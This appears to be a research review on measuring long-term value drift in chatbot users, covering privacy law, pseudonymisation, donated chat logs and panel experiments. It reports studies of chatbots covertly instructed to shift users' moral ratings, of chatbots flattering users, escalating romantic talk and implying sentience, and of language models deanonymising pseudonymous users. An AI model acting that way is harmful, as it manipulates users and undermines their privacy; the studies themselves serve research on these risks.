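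The provider may keep a total that includes Teresa's score after her deletion request, provided that nobody can recover her score from it. Suppose the family duty scores of 500 users add up to 2,000, and the provider publishes a corrected total of 1,997 after removing her. Anyone who knows both totals and knows that she left can work out that she scored 3. The EDPB's anonymisation guidelines treat group figures as potentially personal data when some technique could extract an individual's data from them.

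Article 89 sets the conditions for all the research exceptions. The provider must have safeguards, such as ethical oversight or a secure computing environment, and must use data that do not identify people whenever such data would serve the purpose. The legal case for linking a user's records therefore depends on what the provider wants to measure. If it wants only the average change in a sign-up cohort, it can sample different people each month and has little reason to link Teresa's records. Its best argument for linkage is that it wants to count how many people moved in each direction. Even then, the calculation above suggests that it should follow a sample rather than every user.

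### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is revising these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It would have changed the definition of personal data so that information is not personal for an organisation with no reasonably likely means of identifying anyone. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus* describes a further proposal, Article 41a, which would let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data fall outside the GDPR for certain organisations.

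The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council would leave the definition unchanged and add an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data are personal, in line with *EDPS v SRB*. The privacy group noyb and its founder, Max Schrems, interpret the text very differently. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports critics' warnings that user IDs, tracking IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data counted as personal.

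On Lewis Silkin's reading, the three-year project would gain little, because the provider holds the account table and the data would stay personal for it and for anyone working on its behalf. An independent university would gain more certainty. The larger change for the provider may be Article 88bis, which would presume that companies processing personal data for AI have an overriding legitimate interest. According to The Paypers, this would cover chats that people wrote years ago. However, a legitimate interest cannot solve the Article 9 problem. The Council also backs a limited exemption for sensitive data in AI development and operation, but the Commission drafted it mainly for sensitive material that ends up in AI data unintentionally, so it would be a poor fit for a project that sets out to score political opinions.

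None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has not adopted a position. Members had already proposed more than 1,000 amendments by August 2026, when Barczentewicz, in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, expected talks to run into 2027.

### When the text identifies its author

Changing users' codes every month is meant to stop anyone from assembling a long record of one person. Whether it works depends on what else is stored with each code.

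In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people for researchers to use. It had replaced each username with a number that stayed the same throughout the three months of data. Within days, *The New York Times* traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who had searched for local services and for people with her surname. AOL withdrew the file, but others had already copied it. The fixed number let the reporters combine clues from many searches, none of which identified her alone. If AOL had changed the numbers every day, they would have had far fewer searches to combine.

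Pseudonyms protected people best when re-identifying them took someone hours of reading. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model with internet access can now do this kind of work. The model identified users of the forum Hacker News from their pseudonymous profiles with high precision, and did the same for people whom an Anthropic chatbot had interviewed. The paper also tests whether models can match people across two collections of pseudonymous text, without the structured data that earlier methods needed. It concludes that the practical difficulty of identifying pseudonymous users no longer protects them.

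A system with high precision is usually right when it names someone, but it may not be able to name most people. Researchers also have to test it on people whose identity they can check, and such people have probably left more traces online than Teresa has. Still, the risk of re-identification will probably grow. According to LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification faster and cheaper, and it advises organisations to reassess the risk periodically. A file that is anonymous at the start of a three-year project may become identifiable before the project ends.

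Chat logs can still contain private information after names are removed. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) described a process that strips out names, contact details and numeric identifiers but leaves private content such as a user's finances or immigration status. If a code replaced Teresa's name, her conversations would still describe a sick father, a job abroad and a brother who wants her home.

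Rotating codes therefore protect Teresa fairly well against someone who obtains only a few rough scores, but poorly against someone who also has the text. Detailed scores fall in between. The EDPB considers individual records easier to re-identify when they contain many precise measurements, so 36 months of ratings on fifty values would be riskier than a yearly rating of high, medium or low on one value. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the EDPB's test also counts links that are only probable or that rest on inference, so a provider could not call the records unconnected just because the codes differ.

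### Re-linking for a good cause

A researcher might propose using the same kind of software to rejoin Teresa's monthly records, purely to study values. Rotation protected her because nobody had a list showing which codes belonged together, and the study would create that list. A dishonest employee could then copy it, a court could demand it, a hacker could steal it, or new management could use it for something else, whatever the researcher intended. Users who had relied on rotation would lose its protection for both past and future conversations.

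The resulting data would also be poor. Suppose 90 percent of the links the software makes between a person's first and last month are correct. That accuracy would be excellent for an intruder but far too low for a study of drift. In the Dutch panel's figures, one false link in 280 added as much variance as everyone's real drift over two years, so one in ten would add about 28 times as much. The true figure might be lower, since the software would tend to confuse people who resemble each other.

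Following each person month by month would be no better, because three years of monthly records require 35 consecutive links. If each link were 99 percent reliable, only about 70 percent of the chains would be correct throughout. At 90 percent reliability, fewer than 3 percent would be.

Software that matches people by what they write is most likely to miss those whose writing has changed. Even if every match were correct, the study would therefore tend to miss the changes in values it was looking for. If Teresa stopped mentioning her father, took up new subjects and dropped the language of duty, her records would be among the hardest to link.

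It would be safer for the provider to ask for consent first, give those who agree a separate, lasting code from the start of the study, and keep rotating everyone else's codes. The provider could then reliably link participants' conversations without creating a list for other users.

### The archive that a US court ordered

For about four and a half months in 2025, a court order required OpenAI to keep conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came from a copyright lawsuit in New York, in which *The New York Times* and other publishers accuse OpenAI of using their articles unlawfully. The publishers wanted these chats as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduces their work.

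In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused a request to preserve everything. On 13 May 2025, she ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025). This overrode deletions by all users of the services covered, whereas the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions. The order applied to ChatGPT's free and paid consumer plans, the Team plan and most use through OpenAI's programming interface, but not to the Enterprise and Edu versions. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein declined to overturn it.

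The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, ended the ongoing duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set apart, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to website domains that the publishers had named.

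OpenAI could not lawfully treat the archive as a research collection, even though the deleted messages in it might help researchers study how users' values change. Many of the people in the archive had asked for their messages to be deleted. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that only a small, audited OpenAI legal and security team can access the data, and only to meet legal obligations.

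It would also have been a poor record of anyone's values. It holds only logs from April to September 2025 that were due for deletion, so it lacks a user's other chats. For someone who deleted ten conversations a month for half a year, the estimated slope of their values would have an error of about 0.9 a year, more than twenty times the typical drift.

The lawsuit's better-known sample, of 20 million chats, is no more useful for this purpose. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to give the plaintiffs the whole de-identified sample. He relied on the sample's reduced size, the removal of identifying details and a protective order that restricts how the parties may use the material. Lee puts the sample at 0.5 percent of OpenAI's logs. A random sample of that proportion would include, on average, one conversation from a person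 who had had 200.

The archive could have helped answer the narrower question of whether deleted chats differ from the ones people keep. When Stein refused to lift the order, he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). In August 2025, MLex reported in *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025) that the court had approved a plan for OpenAI to sample chats marked for deletion. Comparing the values expressed in deleted and kept chats would show whether people who change their minds erase more of what they wrote. But the plan served only the lawsuit, and the legal hold did not allow such a study.

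## Donated ChatGPT histories: three years of logs from 300 people

Teresa may already have the long record that outside researchers lack. If she kept her chats, she can export both of her messages from ChatGPT in one dated file and give it to researchers, a practice called data donation. Karnam and colleagues collected 300 donated histories in a dataset called InVivoGPT, which contains about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Each history comes from one account, so researchers can tell which conversations belong together. The team studied what people used ChatGPT for and how they treated it, but did not score the users' values.

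### From an access request to a dataset

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to see the personal data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a second study of part of the same data, cites Article 15(3), which entitles people to a copy. Half of the donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, and the rest lived in the United States, where the GDPR rarely applies but OpenAI offers the same data export.

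Karnam and colleagues recruited ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Donors requested an export of their data from OpenAI and uploaded it to the researchers' website. The export contains every conversation the user has kept, with the time and the model used, as well as ratings, shared chats, uploaded files and a profile with the user's name, phone number and email address. The researchers required the conversations, made most of the rest optional, and never collected the profile. They paid $5 for the conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 for the optional files.

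An ethics board approved the study, and donors gave explicit consent after the researchers explained the risks. The researchers promised not to share the data with third parties and to delete it within three years of the project's end. They labeled the chats with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so that no company besides OpenAI would see them.

Unlike WildChat's users, donors could not have adjusted what they wrote for the study, because they consented after writing their messages. Consenting afterward also lets people inspect what they are giving away in principle, but the average InVivoGPT donor would have had to reread about 2,750 exchanges to do so.

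*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), by contrast, told donors that it could not delete their ChatGPT histories on request, because it kept no link between the person and the file. That makes donors harder to trace, but researchers can't match a person's first donation to a second one made two years later.

### Nearly two years per person

The table compares the donors with Karnam and colleagues' random sample of 300 heavy WildChat users. An exchange is one user message and the chatbot's reply.

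| | InVivoGPT donors | Heavy WildChat users |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversations** | 138,231 | 125,495 |
| **Exchanges** | 825,672 | 327,597 |
| **Exchanges per conversation** | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| **Average length of a conversation** | 16.6 hours | 0.4 hours |
| **Average period of activity** | 714 days | 333 days |

People returned to some of the long conversations days later. The 714 days are probably the time between a person's first and last use, since donors averaged only 461 conversations each.

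The formula used earlier for Claude's retention window gives an error of about 0.08 in one person's estimated yearly drift, based on 461 evenly spaced scores over 714 days. That is twice the typical drift of 0.04. If only one conversation in ten revealed anything about family duty, the error would be 0.26. Averaging 300 people would reduce that to about 0.015, if their errors were independent. A dataset this size could therefore be enough to detect a typical drift in the group's average, but not in Teresa alone.

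### What changed

GPT-4o labelled each conversation by topic and by whether the user treated ChatGPT as an adviser, an assistant or a companion. It also labelled personal disclosures, human-like language, and whether the user followed ChatGPT's suggestions for continuing the conversation. Most of the changes became stronger after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

| Monthly measure | Earlier | Later |
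|---|---|---|
| **Topic diversity per participant** | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| **Participants who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once** | about 40% | nearly 70% |
| **Companion share of the average participant's exchanges** | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| **Conversations in which the participant followed a suggestion** | about 11% | almost 50% |
| **Participants who disclosed personal data** | 60–70% | over 90% |

Health was the most common topic, at 10.1 percent of conversations, followed by finance at 9.4 percent. Conversations on GPT-4o were a third more likely to be about health than those on GPT-3.5, and less than half as likely to be about programming.

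Topic diversity is measured as Shannon diversity, which is zero for someone who sticks to one topic and rises as they spread their conversations over more. If the researchers used natural logarithms, a score of 1.0 corresponds to an even split among 2.7 topics, and 1.7 to an even split among 5.5. But the number of conversations limits the score. Someone with three conversations in a month can score at most 1.1, even if all three are on different topics, while someone with six can reach 1.8. Greater use could therefore raise a person's score without any change in their interests, and Karnam and colleagues report no adjustment for this.

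The rise in companion use has the same weakness. If 5 percent of everyone's exchanges were companion exchanges, about 40 percent of people with ten exchanges a month would have at least one, compared with 69 percent of people with 23. More chatting alone could produce the whole increase from 40 to nearly 70 percent. The companion share of exchanges, which grew much less, is better evidence of a change in how people used ChatGPT because it does not automatically rise with volume.

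GPT-4o's labels were also imperfect. On a sample of 50 conversations, it was right about topics 70 percent of the time, roles 72 percent, suggestions 75 percent, personal data 79 percent and human-like language 82 to 83 percent. These accuracy figures can't be compared directly with the agreement scores between human raters, which are Cohen's kappas. Karnam and colleagues do compare them, and because the two sets of numbers are close, they consider the tasks almost as hard for people. If the sample had the same mix of roles as the full dataset, the 72 percent accuracy on roles would correspond to a kappa of about 0.54, well below the 0.78 between the human raters.

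### When the chatbot changes

The share of ChatGPT's messages that contained human-like language, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30 to 60 percent. For users' messages, it stayed between 20 and 30 percent. Karnam and colleagues conclude that the model changed more than the people did. On some of their other measures, a change in the model could look like a change in its users.

Suppose Teresa always follows two in five of ChatGPT's suggestions. If ChatGPT makes one suggestion in every four conversations, she follows one in 10 percent of her conversations. If a new version makes one suggestion in every conversation, she follows one in 40 percent of them, although she is no more willing to follow a suggestion than before.

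The researchers also found that the proportion of participants who had a conversation in which they followed a suggestion caught up with the proportion who had one in which they followed none. Their scoring rule favours this result even if people become no more willing to follow suggestions, because it counts a conversation as followed if the user took up even one. With three suggestions per conversation, Teresa would follow at least one in 78 percent of her conversations without changing her habits. The share of individual suggestions that people follow, which was 43 percent over the whole period, would be a better measure of willingness, though it would also depend on how good the suggestions were.

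Companion use could rise for similar reasons. GPT-4o classified the user's role from the whole conversation, so warmer replies from ChatGPT may have made the same request look more like companion use. The new model also had better voice features, and people treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2 percent of spoken exchanges, compared with 13.7 percent of others.

A study of values would face the same problem. In 2024, ChatGPT might draft Teresa's resignation letter and stop. A later version might ask how she feels about leaving her job for her father, and her answer would give the scorer evidence that the earlier chat lacked. ChatGPT's memory could have the opposite effect. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* describes how the system stores details likely to be useful later. Once it has stored her father's illness, Teresa has less reason to mention him, and a scorer that treats silence as indifference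 would record a decline in family duty. Scoring only the first message of each conversation would remove the influence of the replies within it, but not the effect of memory or of habits formed in earlier chats.

### Comparing people with their own past

Karnam and colleagues calculated several of their measures for each donor, then averaged them across the donors active each month. The dataset covers three years, but donors had less than two years of history on average, so many donors in the 2025 figures were absent in early 2023. The invented example below shows why that matters. Ana and Ben use ChatGPT throughout, while Carla and Dan join later.

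| Companion share of exchanges | Nobody changes | People change |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana, early and late** | 4%, 4% | 4%, 8% |
| **Ben, early and late** | 6%, 6% | 6%, 10% |
| **Carla, late only** | 12% | 8% |
| **Dan, late only** | 14% | 10% |
| **Monthly average, early and late** | 5%, 9% | 5%, 9% |
| **Average change in Ana and Ben** | 0 points | +4 points |

The monthly averages are identical in both cases. Subtracting each person's earlier figure from their later one, for Ana and for Ben, distinguishes the two cases, and InVivoGPT contains the records needed to do this. Karnam and colleagues do not report this comparison, so their monthly trends cannot show how much individuals changed.

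A larger donation study did make the comparison. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people. It is independent of OpenAI's study, which has a similar title. Software labelled each conversation as asking for information, getting a task done, or expressing feelings and reflections. For 449 people with long histories, the researchers compared the first three active months with the last three, a median of 20 months apart. The share of expressive conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, and it rose for 81 percent of the individuals.

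This result shows both net and gross change in the labels, which InVivoGPT's monthly averages cannot do. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say that people may have learned that sharing more about themselves gets better answers, or that newer models may have prompted them to share more, but the result does not establish why the labels changed.

The figures for people who started in 2022 or 2023 and those who started in 2024 rose almost in parallel, and differed by an average of only 2.7 points at the same date. If experience alone had driven the increase, each year of use would have added about 8 points, and the earlier group should have been well ahead. The small gap fits a cause that affected everyone at the same time, such as a new model, although the newcomers could also have been more expressive from the start.

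Human checks confirmed only 35 percent of the conversations the software labelled expressive. Many of the others were requests for information or help that included some personal detail. If 15 percent of all conversations had received the label, the software would have wrongly applied it to about one in ten conversations that were not expressive. Yet in the early data it labelled only a few percent of all conversations expressive, so it must have made this mistake less often then. Part of the increase may therefore come from people adding personal details to ordinary requests, and comparing people with their own past would not correct for that.

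### From uses to values

Using ChatGPT more often as a companion or for health questions doesn't mean a person's values have changed. Teresa could do both while her sense of family duty stayed the same. To track that sense of duty, researchers would have to score the position she takes in each relevant conversation, not just its topic or tone.

In InVivoGPT, when GPT-4o detected political opinions, religious beliefs or other personal data, it recorded the exact passage and the type of disclosure. The published results count how often people made such disclosures, but researchers could start with the recorded passages to study what those people believed. They would have to exclude role-play, which made up 43.3 percent of companion conversations. They would also need to check that the donors' consent covered the new purpose and finish before the promised deletion.

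A smaller study, *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to moral questions. It analyzed 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude. One of its labels covers requests for a moral verdict, such as whether the user was unreasonable to set a boundary. Like Anthropic's ratings of value judgment distortion, the label doesn't record which way the user leaned. Over nearly four years, people increasingly asked chatbots to interpret situations and make decisions for them. The study pooled everyone's messages by three-month period, so new users could have contributed to this increase.

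Participants gave the researchers only the labels, not their conversations. This protects them well, but nobody can later rescore the conversations for family duty. Participants also saw a report on their own habits, and 19 of the 52 then said they wanted to rely less on AI for answers. If researchers asked for a second donation a year later, the report itself might have changed what people wrote.

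Before seeing the report, only 12 of the 52 had correctly named their most common use of AI. Researchers can therefore use donated logs to correct people's accounts of what they do, though they can correct accounts of values less easily.

### Who donates, and what is missing

The entry rules for InVivoGPT favoured people whose use had lasted or grown. If two people each had 30 conversations in 2023, and one then had 200 more while the other stopped, only the first could join. A study of donors would therefore tend to find deepening use even if many people were losing interest. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella set no such minimum for joining, and at least half of their donors had too few conversations to qualify for InVivoGPT. But their within-person comparison required 30 conversations over at least 12 months.

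Many eligible people do not donate. Of the 932 people who began Cheng and colleagues' survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) collected histories from 82 people. Some worried about being judged, even though the researchers removed personal details and kept only the resulting analysis. Participants could review their chats and delete any of them before sharing the rest. That gives Teresa control, but she might delete the quarrel with her brother. Chats that people deleted before exporting are missing from every donated history, which creates the risk of bias described earlier for ChatGPT's cohorts.

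Donors also give away information about others. Details of family and friends were among the most common personal data in InVivoGPT, and Teresa's history would reveal her father's illness without his consent. *RealCompanion* (2026), which released conversations from ten users of a companion app, obtained each participant's explicit consent under Article 9 and replaced names throughout. Neither measure required consent from the people the participants discussed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella removed names on the donor's device before upload, but they acknowledge that no software reliably removes descriptions of other people or life events. They therefore published only labels, and they offer academics controlled access to part of the text, which would let others score those conversations for values without making them public.

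### Logs from people who report harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people, chosen because they reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers found many of these donors through a support group and excluded logs without signs of delusion. A language model applied 28 labels to the messages. In a check, it agreed with the human majority 77.9 percent of the time, about the same as InVivoGPT's average accuracy.

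More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement, and 15.5 percent of users' messages showed delusional thinking. Moore and colleagues also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after others.

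These are correlations, and a study with no unharmed users for comparison cannot show which patterns lead to delusion or how common it is. InVivoGPT covers more ordinary use, but its monthly averages could hide a severe change in a few people. Moore and colleagues could see such changes by reading individual histories. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. The researchers also had evidence from outside the logs, because journalists had investigated some cases and many participants gave interviews that supported what they had written. However, many logs did not contain a person's whole history with chatbots, so the beginning of a change could be missing.

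## Panels and experiments that ask the same people again

Donated histories show what people wrote to a chatbot but include no separate measure of their values. Researchers can add one by recruiting people in advance. With participants' consent, they give everyone a values questionnaire, observe or assign chatbot use, and then ask the same people the same questions again. These participants form a consented panel. If Teresa had joined one in April 2024, she would have rated the importance of family duty then and again in July 2026, whatever she had told the chatbot in between. Researchers could have linked her two answers even if she had changed phones or deleted chats.

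Questionnaires let researchers ask people directly about the values they hold, rather than rely on the values they express in chats. But to find out whether a chatbot caused a change, researchers have to assign the conversations themselves, because observing chatbot use in a panel can't establish the cause. Two experiments from 2026 did this, and their results seem to conflict on how long the effects last.

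### A chatbot with orders to persuade

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each one was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. Fourteen to 16 days later, 47 of them rated all eight once more.

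For four of the descriptions, the chatbot had hidden instructions to persuade the participant to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the participant had answered above 5 and for strictness if below 5. For the other four, a different chatbot made small talk, for example about whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
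|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people)** | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| **Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people)** | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| **Small talk (47 people)** | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report very large effects. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, was 1.58 for strictness and 0.83 for leniency right after the chat. Two weeks later it was 2.27 for strictness (the abstract gives 2.07) and 1.05 for leniency. Dividing the average shifts by the pooled standard deviation of the ratings gives smaller but still substantial effects of about 0.95 for strictness on both occasions, and 0.58 and then 0.69 for leniency. The second and third ratings did not differ significantly, although the abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks.

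The two-week result is weaker than it looks because of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Someone who rates the manager 8 in an irritable mood will probably choose a lower number next time. The persuading chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The average change in the small-talk ratings does not correct for this, because those ratings started near the middle and any drift down from high ratings and up from low ones could cancel out.

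To check, the researchers separated the small-talk ratings that began above 5 from those that began below. Neither group changed significantly during the five-minute chat, so the immediate effect holds up. But by the follow-up, the small-talk ratings that began high had fallen too, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means the gap between the two conditions had narrowed.

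The average first rating was about 6. If ratings made two weeks apart correlate at 0.7, a group that starts 1.4 points above that average should fall by about 0.4 from regression to the mean alone. Subtracting this rough estimate from the observed fall of 0.67 leaves about 0.25, half of the shift measured right after the chat. The same calculation for strictness leaves about 0.6 of the original 1.25 points. On these assumptions, some of the persuasion lasted two weeks, but much of it faded.

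The experiment also doesn't show whether the participants' general values changed. They rated the same eight cases each time, so they may have changed their opinion about one manager without caring any less about fairness. Their views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed much less. The chatbot's overall effect on those views was modest and had disappeared two weeks later.

### A chatbot with orders to stay neutral

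In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested a chatbot that was not meant to persuade anyone. They recruited 200 American adults for a single session, which lasted a median of 29 minutes. Each participant read three real dilemmas from Reddit in turn and wrote advice on each. In one, which resembles Teresa's, a 23-year-old who helps pay the rent and cares for a sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease on a home two hours away.

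After each piece of advice, participants answered 19 questions from the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire described earlier, one for each value. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their answers, so that someone who rated everything highly would not seem to have stronger priorities. They then combined the answers into a score for personal focus, which rises when people give more weight to independence, pleasure, achievement and power, and falls when they give more weight to tradition, conformity, security and the welfare of others.

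Only the second dilemma involved AI. The researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They told the models to help participants think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The conversations lasted up to ten minutes. The remaining 50 people read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma and could not reply to it.

Compared with the readers, people who chatted moved towards personal focus by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini on the questionnaire's six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the change came from higher ratings for achievement and power, while ratings for concern for others barely fell. After the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the differences from the readers were between −0.06 and +0.08 points.

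The conversation also took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading, so the extra time spent thinking may have contributed to the shift. The effect clearly shrank, but the experiment was too small to show that it vanished. With 50 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.37 points, or 0.44 standard deviations, so it would probably have missed a lasting shift of 0.1 standard deviations.

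### Why the results do not conflict

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect how long a change lasts.

| | Teng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot's instructions** | Move the rating in a set direction | Help people think; recommend nothing |
| **Comparison** | Small talk on another subject | Fixed AI-written text on the same dilemma |
| **What people rated** | The cases they had discussed | General priorities, after a new dilemma |
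| **Last measurement** | 14 to 16 days later | Later in the same session |
| **Result** | Shift still present, size uncertain | Shift close to zero |

A person can remember an argument about a particular case for weeks. An ordinary conversation may draw attention to some priorities until the subject changes, without altering the priorities themselves. Teresa might still judge her own case more leniently two weeks after a chatbot argued that she owed her father less than she thought. If the chatbot had only helped her weigh her options, she might place more importance on her own ambitions for half an hour.

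To test this explanation, researchers could randomly assign people to one of the two kinds of conversation, then ask everyone about the case they discussed, a new case and their general values, immediately afterward and again months later. Neither experiment can measure the effect of hundreds of ordinary conversations over two years.

Temporary shifts also complicate studies of logs. Rahman and colleagues warn that a values profile collected just after a chat may partly reflect the chat, and they suggest measuring beforehand or after a delay. Researchers running a panel can do this, but those who score logs always measure people during a conversation. The temporary shift in this experiment was about five times the typical drift over two years, which was 0.08 standard deviations. If a new model produced a stronger temporary effect than its predecessor, users' scores would change even if their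 values outside the chat did not.

### Surveys, assigned use and logs together

The closest existing model for a larger study is OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab's research on emotional use of ChatGPT, published in 2025. It combined questionnaires, assigned conversations and automated analysis of logs. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its four-week randomised trial in full.

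The researchers gave 2,539 people special ChatGPT accounts to use for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice. They also assigned each person personal topics, such as gratitude, impersonal topics, such as the history of technology, or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups in all. Participants agreed to let the researchers analyse their conversations individually, and OpenAI removed identifying details before passing the text to MIT.

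Every week, participants answered questions about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. The 981 who finished were slightly less lonely by the end and had slightly less contact with others. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers set only a minimum amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to chat more.

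The trial helped explain a pattern in OpenAI's ordinary logs. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most signs of emotional use appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when people in the trial were randomly assigned to voice or text, voice users did not show more of these signs, and text users often showed more. The researchers conclude that people who want emotional engagement tend to choose voice. An analyst with only the ordinary logs could have wrongly concluded that using voice increases emotional use.

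OpenAI also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode outside the trial. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by voice messages on any day joined the group and stayed in it. Roughly half the group had at least 14 days of use. For each of these users, software calculated the share of each day's conversations that showed a given emotional sign and fitted a straight line to the daily shares. Most lines were flat or fell, and a few rose.

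An analyst would want the same kind of slope for Teresa's sense of duty, but these slopes are hard to interpret for two reasons. People entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, so some were probably at a peak and would have declined anyway. Noise would also make some lines rise and others fall even if nobody had changed. If the software had scored family duty on 14 days spread over three months, the error in each person's slope would be about 3.7 standard deviations a year, more than 90 times the typical drift.

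OpenAI surveyed users as well, through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, and received 4,076 responses. For about 400 people, it could compare survey answers with logs. Those who called ChatGPT a friend also showed more emotional signs in their conversations. A values panel could use the same comparison to test whether software scores for family duty agree with people's own answers. OpenAI ran its survey only once, but a panel would need to survey people at least twice to learn whether the two measures also change together.

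None of this work measured values. Researchers could fairly easily add a values questionnaire to the trial's design, but four weeks is too short to detect slow drift. Phang and colleagues doubt that it was long enough even to detect changes in emotional wellbeing.

### What weekly questions reveal

Two measurements show how much someone changed, but not how they changed in between. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai chatted once a week with a plain chatbot built for the study. After each chat, they rated the chatbot on 22 scales. The researchers compared these ratings with the ones users had given their own companions.

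In the second week, the new chatbot compared significantly worse with people's own companions on 16 of the 22 scales, but the gap narrowed in the third and fourth weeks. Stopping after two weeks would have suggested that people were losing interest, and surveying them only in the first and fourth weeks would have missed most of the dip.

Part of the recovery could be due to dropout. The study had 110 participants in the first week, then 95, 91 and 84. If those who left had liked the chatbot least, the average would have risen without anyone changing their opinion. The same can happen when people quit a ChatGPT cohort. Hwang and colleagues reduced this problem by using statistical models that allow for each person's usual level. The results can still be misleading if the opinions of those who left would have changed differently from those of the people who stayed.

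Weekly questions would be excessive for tracking slow changes in values. Researchers could instead question a panel for several weeks around a major event, such as the release of a new model, and otherwise once or twice a year.

### How many people a panel needs

Suppose that researchers want to detect an average change of 0.05 standard deviations, slightly more than the typical person's drift in a year. They want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the change if it is real, and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The number of people they need is:

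*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / 0.05²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent power. If scores have a variance of 1 on each date, the difference between one person's two scores has a variance of 2 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between them. If *r* is 0.7, the variance of the difference is 0.6, and the panel needs about 1,900 people.

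If the researchers draw different people on each date, the scores are unrelated, the variance is 2, and they need about 6,300 people each time. The panel needs fewer because each person's usual level cancels out.

A trial that compares the change in two groups, such as people with an old and a new chatbot, has to account for the noise in both. The variances add up to 1.2 (0.6 + 0.6), so the trial needs about 3,800 people per group. If 40 percent of participants leave before the second questionnaire, researchers need to divide the panel and trial figures by 0.6, the share who stay.

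| Design | People with usable answers | People to recruit if 40% leave |
|---|---|---|
| **One panel, measured twice** | 1,900 | 3,100 |
| **Fresh sample on each date** | 6,300 per date | Does not apply |
| **Two-group trial, measured twice** | 3,800 per group | 6,300 per group |

The loss of 40 percent is a moderate assumption. Only 39 percent of the people who enrolled in the OpenAI and MIT trial completed it. At that rate, the two-group trial would have to recruit about 9,700 people per group. If it paid $100 to everyone who finished, as the OpenAI and MIT trial did, the payments alone would total about $750,000.

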